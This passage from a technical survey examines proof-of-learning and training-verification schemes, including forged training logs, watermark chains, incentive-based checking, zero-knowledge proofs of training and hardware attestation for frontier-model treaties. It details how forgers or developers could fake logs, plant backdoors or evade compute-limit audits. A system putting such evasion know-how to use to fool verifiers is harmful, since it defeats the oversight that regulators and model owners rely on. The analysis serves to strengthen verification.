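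The gap in the third step is more serious. Chang and colleagues argue informally that honest updates have at least as much entropy as rigged ones. Their proof requires honest updates to have strictly more, but they support this only with the same informal argument. Their definition of a rigged program restricts where the program ends, but not how it gets there. A program could take a different route for every data set and still end at the stolen weights. Its updates might then have as much entropy as honest ones, so the theorem assumes most of what it was meant to prove.

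### How much do the two assumptions leave to prove?

Assumption 1 is close to the cheapness assumption. Under it, no program except a rigged one can reach the stolen weights with less computation than honest training. Chang and colleagues argue that a thief with such a program could train their own model and wouldn't need to steal one. That argument is reasonable for programs that work without the stolen weights. But the assumption also covers programs that use the stolen weights and succeed only with certain data. A thief couldn't train a new model with one of those, so the argument gives no reason to rule them out.

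They also argue that honest trainers usually use the best algorithms available. That may be true, but the best algorithm for finding good weights isn't necessarily the best one for reaching weights the thief already has.

Assumption 2 resembles Jia and colleagues' argument that undoing a training step takes at least as much computation as performing it. Chang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one. They also cite evidence that known methods of finding suitable data require a lot of computation.

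The general argument fails for the earlier example of a single weight that learns an average. A thief can calculate in a few operations what average a batch needs to move that weight to a chosen value, then fill the batch with copies of that number. Running the training step on an ordinary batch can easily take longer, because it means adding up all the batch's numbers. Nobody has a formula for constructing such a batch for deep networks, but ruling one out is the kind of result that a theory of optimisation was meant to provide.

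Like Jia and colleagues' argument, Assumption 2 doesn't stop a thief from using fewer steps, so the proof relies on Assumption 1 for that.

### Can the verifier recover realistic data?

Measuring mutual information for a whole trajectory is impractical, because a trajectory can contain hundreds or thousands of checkpoints with hundreds of thousands of weights each. Chang and colleagues therefore compare training to communication, with the training data as the message, the training program as a noisy channel, and the trajectory as what the receiver gets. More mutual information makes the message easier to reconstruct, so they propose that the verifier try to reconstruct realistic training data from the log and treat success as evidence of honesty.

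The same test should expose invented data. At least one realistic data set, the real one, reproduces the trajectory in an honest log, but there may be none that reproduces a trajectory with made-up checkpoints.

The verifier carries out the check in three stages:

1. **Structure and start.** The verifier checks the format of the log and tests the starting weights, as in Jia and colleagues' scheme.
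2. **Data synthesis.** The verifier starts from a logged checkpoint and runs the prover's program on a small set of synthetic pictures. It then adjusts the pictures to bring the result closer to a later logged checkpoint. In the experiments it did this 300 times, using a technique called trajectory matching that researchers developed for compressing training sets.
3. **Evaluation.** The verifier trains new networks on the synthetic pictures and measures their accuracy on real test pictures. The claimant whose log gives the highest average accuracy wins.

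The theorem doesn't guarantee that this procedure works, because information theory describes the performance of the best possible decoder, while the verifier uses one particular search method that might do badly on an honest log. The check also offers less privacy than it seems to, because the verifier favours logs from which it can recover data similar to the training data, even though it never receives the training data itself.

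Chang and colleagues tested the check on seven forged logs for each combination of network and data set. They divided the honest log's score by the forged log's score, so a ratio above 1 means the honest prover wins. The table gives the ratio for the most successful forgery in each case.

| Network and data | 10 synthetic pictures | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
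| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the most synthetic pictures, the honest log always scored higher than the forged one, by ratios of 1.07 to 1.41. (For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the paper's breakdown by type of forgery gives 1.16 instead of 1.30.) With 100 pictures on CIFAR-10, the forged log scored higher on all three networks, and almost twice as high on the smallest.

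So the result depends on a setting that the theory doesn't determine. A verifier with too few pictures would award the model to the thief, and the scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. Using more pictures takes more computation, a trade-off that Chang and colleagues leave for future work. The ratios tend to be higher for larger networks and harder data, which is encouraging. But the lowest winning ratio is 1.07, a small margin for a score that averages only three trained networks.

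Rigged programs were the hardest forgeries to detect in five of the six combinations. This makes sense, because honest training is the limiting case of a rigged program, with no pull toward the stolen weights. A weaker pull saves the thief less computation but makes the log look more like one from honest training. The theorem doesn't relate the size of the saving to the size of the gap, so a thief who saves only 10% of the computation might be very hard to detect.

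The check also only ranks the claimants and has no passing score, so the best forger wins if the real trainer doesn't come forward. This is a serious problem even in ownership disputes, since the owner may not know that someone has claimed the model. The scheme as it stands is no use for inspecting AI developers, because the inspector has only one log and nothing to rank it against.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation still lacks a strict security proof, and that choosing the right prover depends on suitable settings.

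### Testing what a model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address the inspector's problem more directly. They want a developer to be able to prove which data produced a given model, which they call proof-of-training-data. Their demanding definition of security requires that the verifier usually reject a false data set from any feasible forger, even one who puts more resources into the forgery than into training.

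Choi and colleagues don't claim to meet this definition. They call their methods "not provably robust" and, citing Fang and colleagues, attribute this to the immature theory of deep learning. The definition itself is another obstacle, because it treats a data set with one altered example as false, and they accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a change that small.

Their main test uses the fact that a language model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

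M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In a genuine training log, the average memorisation of a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. Checkpoints fabricated by blending other checkpoints lack this pattern. If a developer joins two runs, the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the data from before the join.

The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose it chooses a cut-off so that 10% of unseen texts show a smaller jump in memorisation over the segment. If the developer had skipped all the declared texts, about 10% of them would fall below the cut-off too. If only 5.5% do, the developer can have skipped at most about 55%, assuming that skipped texts behave like unseen ones. In simulations, the estimate distinguished honest segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the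 data.

Running these tests on 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the original training computation. The verifier then replays only the segments that look suspicious. The tests therefore partly solve the problem of recognising false intervals from the log alone, although the evidence for the pattern is experimental. Choi and colleagues found it in GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The pattern seems clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

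The memorisation test can't detect hidden extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Large additions can be detected from how far the weights move. In the experiments, the weights moved visibly further when a segment included 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more from a different source. Smaller additions can go undetected, and so can small direct changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

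Their other main idea is to make the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the contents of the data set. The developer hashes the entire data set together with a 32-bit number they choose, and the hash determines both. Changing a single letter in the data set gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order.

This makes a training run much harder to forge, because the forger can no longer choose a convenient starting point or adjust the batches along the way. If the rules also fix the optimiser and its settings, a forger who needs a valid log must either try different seeds, each of which takes a full training run, or find a data set that leads to the stolen weights from almost any starting point and in almost any order.

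The second option is easy in the example of learning an average, where any data with the right average will do. It looks much harder for deep networks, since Fang and colleagues found that independent runs on the same data end far apart. But they tested ordinary data, and a forger could use specially made data. Choi and colleagues suggest that finding a suitable start may be infeasible, but they don't prove it. They also treat the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function with perfectly random outputs, which no real hash function is. Even so, the infeasibility of finding a suitable start seems a better assumption to rely on than the original one about how much computation a forgery needs, because it has to rule out fewer ways of cheating.

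### A chain of watermarks

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces replay with watermarks, which are patterns of bits that someone with the right key can read from a model's weights. The trainer divides the run into stretches called shards and gives each shard its own watermark. The trainer's identity, a number from the verifier and a hash of the previous shard's final weights determine the new watermark. Training on the shard continues until at least 99% of the watermark's bits are readable.

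To check a shard, the verifier works out the watermark from the checkpoint before it and compares that with the watermark read from the checkpoint after it. The verifier accepts if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on public test data. The check needs no training data. Deng and colleagues say it takes 1.5% to 10% of the training time, though their timings range from about 1.4% to almost 20%.

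A matching watermark shows that whoever made the second checkpoint had access to the first. It doesn't show that training on any particular data turned the first into the second. A developer who trained on forbidden data could embed every watermark as required and still pass verification.

Deng and colleagues define security as a game in which the forger receives all the real checkpoints and wins by producing a different pair that passes, with less computation than honestly training that shard would take. They call the scheme secure if, assuming a secure hash function, no feasible forger wins more than negligibly often. But they never prove that a secure hash function guarantees this, and it is hard to see how they could. A secure hash prevents a forger from choosing the watermark freely, but it doesn't guarantee that putting a given watermark into a network without making the network worse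 takes much computation.

The evidence for this comes from two attacks. In one, the forger overwrites selected weights. This took only 1% to 6% of the time honest training takes, but it damaged the models. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 80% in the mildest case, and by much more in most others. Whether such a forgery fails therefore depends on the accuracy the verifier requires.

In the other attack, the forger retrains the whole model to embed a new watermark, which took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as long as honest training. However, these times apply only to the attacks Deng and colleagues ran. They chose the number of retraining rounds themselves and didn't look for the fastest attack that would work.

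The retrained models kept most of their accuracy, and their forged watermarks were typically more than 95% readable, so the models would have met both conditions of the check. Deng and colleagues count the attack as a failure because the owner's watermark was still partly readable, which would let a marketplace identify the real owner. As with Chang and colleagues' ranking, the marketplace can do this only if it has the owner's claim to compare.

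It also requires a lower threshold. In four of the 24 cases, the match with the owner's watermark fell below the 70% that the verifier requires, with a low of 63.5%. A 63.5% match is still strong evidence of copying, because random bits would match about 50% of the time, with a typical deviation of only about two percentage points for a 512-bit watermark.

Deng and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who want to sell models in marketplaces that refuse those without valid watermarks. The scheme does not cover someone who steals a model for private use.

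### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues change the security goal rather than the training log. They want a blockchain to pay people for training models instead of solving puzzles that waste energy. They see no way to catch every cheater efficiently without a better theory of deep learning, so they require only that cheating be unprofitable, a property they call incentive security.

The system issues a task along with the random seeds, so a model trained earlier won't match them. The trainer splits the work into T stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. The verifier picks α stages at random and replays them exactly.

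Suppose honest training costs M and pays R. The trainer does a share ρ of the stages honestly and skips the rest at no cost, and q is the chance of passing the check. A trainer who is caught pays a fine of γR. Without competition from other trainers, the expected profit is

u = q · R − (1 − q) · γR − ρM

Let T = 1,000, R = 2M and γ = 0, so that a cheater who is caught loses only the payment. With one random check, q equals ρ, and the profit is 2ρM − ρM = ρM. This is highest when ρ = 1, so a single check is enough to make honesty the best choice.

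Competition gives trainers a reason to hurry, because only the first to finish gets paid. Under Theorem 6.1, which covers this case, 16 checks are enough with these numbers if competition is moderate and the pay makes honest work profitable. The required number of checks grows only with the logarithm of T, and with a fine comparable to the payment, it doesn't need to grow at all (Theorem 6.2).

This is much weaker than soundness. A trainer who skips one stage out of 1,000 still passes 16 checks 98.4% of the time. But skipping it saves only 0.001M, while the expected loss of payment is 0.032M, so the trainer loses on average by cheating.

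That reasoning works only if the cheater gains nothing beyond the saved computation. In this example, a cheater profits from planting a backdoor in one stage if the backdoor is worth more than about 3% of the cost of training. Deterring a cheater who stands to gain ten times the cost of training would require a fine of more than 600 times that cost. Zhao and colleagues recognise that a trainer may profit from a corrupted model and suggest adding anomaly detection, but leave the details to future work.

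The theorems also assume that replay is exact. Assigned seeds fix the order of the data but not how different machines round numbers. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues propose using high precision and a tolerance too small for any "meaningful" attack. This in effect assumes reproducibility again. The methods for exact replay described earlier could replace that assumption, but they are somewhat slower.

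Verifiers also want to save computation. If honesty is the best choice for trainers, nobody cheats, so a verifier can approve every log without checking it. But once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this if verifiers report only "pass" or "fail" and honest checking costs anything (Theorem 5.2).

Their solution is to have the trainer run some of the stages with one of two alternative seeds and commit in advance to which stages these are. The verifier can discover these stages only by replaying them, and earns a reward for each one it finds. If a fifth of the stages are marked this way, a reward of 11 times the cost of replaying a stage is enough to make honest checking the verifier's best choice (Theorem 6.3). However, a false stage can now pass as a marked stage half the time, so the earlier example needs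 31 checks instead of 16.

Paying the trainer by majority vote would make cheating profitable. Zhao and colleagues consider five verifiers who each check 50 of 1,000 stages, one of which is false. Each verifier has a 1/40 chance of catching it, but the chance that a majority do is only 0.015%. That is too small to outweigh the 0.1% of the training cost that the cheater saves. Zhao and colleagues therefore pay the trainer in proportion to the number of verifiers who approve.

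In experiments on small image classifiers, each of the five verifiers needed about 6% of the training time to check 50 stages, or roughly 30% in total. Neither the theorems nor the experiments cover a trainer who colludes with the verifiers, a case Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

| Scheme | Guarantee | Assumption that carries it | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunpeng Liu and colleagues | None proved | The thief has little of the training data | Small CIFAR-10 network, in Chang and colleagues' test |
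| Chang and colleagues | Theorem comparing information in honest and rigged logs, with gaps in the proof; no error rate for the check | Any cheap forgery uses a rigged program or unrealistic data | Image classifiers up to ResNet34 |
| Choi and colleagues | None proved; tests for particular kinds of cheating | Models remember recent data in a recognisable pattern, and the hash behaves like a random oracle | Language models with 124 million weights, and up to 1 billion for some tests |
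| Deng and colleagues | Security defined but not proved | Adding a watermark without harming accuracy costs as much as training | Small image and text classifiers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Theorem that honest work pays best | Cheaters gain only saved computation, replay is exact, and nobody colludes | Small image classifiers, 1,000 epochs |

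## Can cryptography or trusted hardware supply the guarantee?

The newer schemes still check a log after the prover has written it. Cryptographic tools can limit what the prover writes, or show that every step is correct without anyone replaying it. Jia and colleagues knew of these tools but chose a method with weaker guarantees that could scale to deep networks.

### Fixing the log before a dispute

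A commitment is a short value that binds someone to a piece of data without revealing it. The usual way to make one is to hash the data together with a secret random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the data and checking the guess. Suppose Alice trains ResNet-20 for 200 epochs, and after each epoch t she computes

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, Wₜ, Bₜ, rₜ)

Here H is the hash function, Wₜ is the checkpoint, Bₜ is the list of batches from that epoch, and rₜ is a fresh random number. She posts each 32-byte result to a public ledger that dates it. The 200 results total 6.4 kilobytes. Each value depends on the one before, so she can't later alter an epoch without changing every value after it.

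Alice finishes training in March and releases the model in April. In May, Bob downloads the weights and claims he trained them. Alice gives the court her checkpoints, batches and random numbers. The court recomputes the hashes and finds that they match the ledger. Bob can produce a log too, but its hashes date from May, so it no longer matters how little computation he needed to invent it.

Timestamps can therefore establish who came first without an assumption about how much computation a forgery takes, as long as the ledger's dates are right and nobody else had the weights before Alice posted. Fang and colleagues write that timestamping prevents any attack that ends at the victim's exact weights, but this is true only if the victim posted first. Posting hashes during training helps. An employee who copies the weights on the last day might post a forged log before Alice's final hash, but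 her first 199 hashes would still be older.

Bob could also claim an altered copy, such as one with its neurons reordered. The copy's hash would be unrelated to that of Alice's model, so the court would have to compare the two models by other means.

The data signatures in the original scheme are commitments too. They prevent the prover from swapping the data later, and they make a forger prepare data for the whole log before submitting it, not just for the stretches the verifier picks. Jia and colleagues favoured releasing the data publicly, but Fang and colleagues argue that this could violate privacy and is unnecessary, since the prover can commit to the data and show it to the verifier over a secure channel.

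None of this ensures that the log is true, so somebody still has to check the training steps. Alice could hash checkpoints that no training run produced. A developer could fabricate a clean-looking log in advance and post its hashes over several months, as though training were under way. The developer could even commit to two logs and later open whichever is more convenient, unless the rules allow only one per model.

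### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the verifier check the training steps without seeing them. The prover commits to the data and the final weights, then proves that running the stated algorithm on that data produces those weights. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

To make such a proof, the prover rewrites training as equations. In the earlier example of a single weight that learns an average, with a learning rate of 0.1, a step from w to w′ on a batch with average m must satisfy

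10w′ = 9w + m

With w = 13 and m = 3, this gives w′ = 12. Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover scales decimals up to whole numbers and adds equations for the rounding. One training step of a deep network takes an enormous number of equations to cover the forward pass, the gradients and the update. Operations that don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication, such as setting negative numbers to zero, need extra equations or a lookup in a public table.

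The verifier avoids checking all the equations by testing them at random. Freivalds' algorithm is a simple example. Suppose the prover claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

A · (B · r) = C · r

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let r be (1, 2). If C is the correct product AB, then A(Br) and Cr both equal (63, 143). If the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and C fails the test. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. A wrong C can pass for some choices of r, but this almost never happens when r is random and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. The sumcheck protocol extends random testing to whole computations, and commitments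 let the verifier run the tests without seeing the matrices.

A separate proof for each step would leave too many proofs to manage, so the prover makes each proof recursive. The proof for step 2 also proves that the prover had a valid proof for step 1, and so on. The last proof covers the entire run and is no larger than the others.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved training steps for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 pictures. The prover needed 15 minutes per step, which was 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs. At that speed, proving a single pass through CIFAR-10 would take more than a month. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and the verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the data set.

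The earlier system *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second per update for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the 15 minutes include the recursion.

A proof of this kind removes the need for two of Fang and colleagues' three assumptions. Arithmetic modulo a prime is exact, so the verifier needs no tolerance for noise. The proof covers every step, so the verifier doesn't have to find a representative subset of steps. Its soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions unrelated to how networks learn. But the proof applies only to training in scaled whole numbers. An ordinary GPU run rounds differently and ends at different weights, so the developer would have to train in scaled whole numbers from the start.

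### Larger models, smaller claims

Researchers have since extended training proofs to much larger models, mostly by proving less about them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning methods such as LoRA the natural starting point because they change few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents proofs that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed data set. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that VeriLoRA, another system for LoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one training step on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 300 steps would take about 21 hours.

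It is also possible to leave out the training steps altogether. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, start from the idea that a correctly trained model should lie close to the optimum. If the curvature of the loss is at least μ in every direction, then

distance to the minimum ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ

so a small gradient over the whole data set is enough to show that w is nearly optimal, however long the run was. The inequality doesn't hold for deep networks, whose losses have many minima. And even where it holds, a stolen model has the same small gradient as the original.

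*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove the loss of a finished language model. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those texts. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification took less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, not measurements of a complete proof.

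The method is fast because the proof contains no gradients or updates. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. They call the result a proof of training, but a thief could produce one as easily as the trainer.

### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They think a different design could reduce the overhead on the training side to a few percent, and they want to use it for agreements between states. Treaties on dangerous technologies have usually depended on inspection, and the researchers argue that the means of inspecting AI training must exist before negotiations start. They would first use the design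 to enforce limits on training compute, such as the threshold of about 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, which currently relies on developers' own reports.

The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data set, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and add the results to a public chain. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write.
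3. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines what to check.
4. The developer recomputes the chosen steps from stored weights and passes the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that proves it ran a given program correctly without revealing the program's inputs. The program confirms that the values match the published hashes and follow from one another.

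The program checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so developers wouldn't have to train in whole numbers. But Freivalds' test no longer works, because A · (B · r) and C · r round differently even when C is correct. Instead, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the program recomputes them with the GPU's own rounding. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are false, the check finds one 37% of the time.

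So far this is mostly a plan. Nobody has built the proof system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype is about three years away. They measured how much deterministic training slowed a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, and found a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, which rose with the length of the texts. After adding an estimate for the hashing, they put the total at 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights. That total leaves out the slowdown from splitting single layers across GPUs, as large runs usually do. Splitting layers requires communication between the GPUs, and in their benchmarks the deterministic settings for that communication reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

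The total also includes very little auditing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of the 405-billion-weight model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps costing $100 million, they suggest a mixture of checks for about $326,000, but only ten cover a full step. Their security analysis uses 1,000 sampled steps, which would give a developer who falsified 1% of the run a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget, and if only one step were false, the chance of finding it would still be only 1%. The cheaper mixture also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, so it should expose widespread fabrication, but it could easily miss a change confined to a few operations. The researchers describe the guarantee as "detection-grade".

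Compute limits are easier to enforce because a developer must do a lot of extra computation to exceed one. Extra training steps produce extra network traffic, and if a developer secretly trains on ten times the declared data, two random checks of the inputs have a 99% chance of exposing it. But these methods cover only training on the monitored machines. The basic design doesn't prove where the starting weights came from, so a developer could do much of the training elsewhere and declare the resulting weights as the starting point.

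Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The network devices need a reliable way to match the traffic on the cables with the values the GPUs computed, and they can't monitor traffic inside a machine. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They think the greatest risk is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for even a million weights. This is true only for the floating-point arithmetic that the design depends on, since Abbaszadeh and colleagues managed 10 million weights with whole numbers. If a floating-point proof at scale turned out to be infeasible, the protocol would need a redesign.

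Hardware faults can also make honest developers fail an audit. Published fault rates suggest 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size. If 100 errors each spoiled a different step out of 100,000, an honest developer would have about a 63% chance of failing an audit of 1,000 random steps. An auditor who forgives occasional errors has to tell them apart from deliberate changes, which is another open problem.

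### Chips that sign what they ran

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they ran, a feature called attestation. The chip holds a secret signing key and encrypts the memory it uses, so the machine's owner can't easily read or change the contents. When a program starts, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the signature can cover a statement such as "this training program, given data with this hash, produced weights with this hash". The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. The chip runs the program normally, so attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

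The verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, current trusted hardware usually gives only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so it also needs an enclosure that prevents tampering or at least records it. The limited protection is a serious weakness for PoL because the prover normally owns the machine. According to the same summary, current systems are also typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

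Trust is even harder to establish between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers governments that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and a government may not want to rely on a rival's supplier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

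Other proposals try to avoid relying on a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing to all data that enters or leaves a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies on network taps to record evidence. Its tentative first choice is to replay random samples of the record in rooms cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

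### Correct training doesn't establish precedence

Zero-knowledge proofs, attested chips and exact replay can all show that a stated computation on committed inputs gives a committed result, but they can't rule out another computation that gives the same result with less work.

In the single-weight example, Bob can reach Alice's result by training honestly on a data set that contains only her final value, and his proof is valid.

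Nobody has published a way for Bob to find a valid training run for Alice's deep network with less computation than training it took, but a proof of correct execution doesn't rule out such a method. The computation needed to make the proof wouldn't stop him either. If he found a valid run a tenth as long as Alice's, he would have only a tenth as many steps to prove.

Keeping the training description private, as the frontier design does, can even help Bob. In the original scheme, the verifier reads the loss function and would notice if it contained the stolen weights. The frontier design's checker accepts only listed operations, which rules out some tricks, but Bob could still start from the stolen weights and obtain a valid proof for a slightly altered model. The proof would therefore also have to establish that the starting weights were random and that the training program was chosen without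 knowledge of the final weights.

Treaty inspectors and companies that outsource training don't need precedence. But inspectors also need evidence that there were no undeclared runs, which a proof about a declared run doesn't provide.

In an ownership dispute, Alice therefore still needs a timestamp, though she can post just a hash of the final weights and add the proof later. If she didn't post anything in time, the court may have two valid proofs for the same weights, and it can prefer hers only by assuming that Bob would have had to do as much work as she did to make his.
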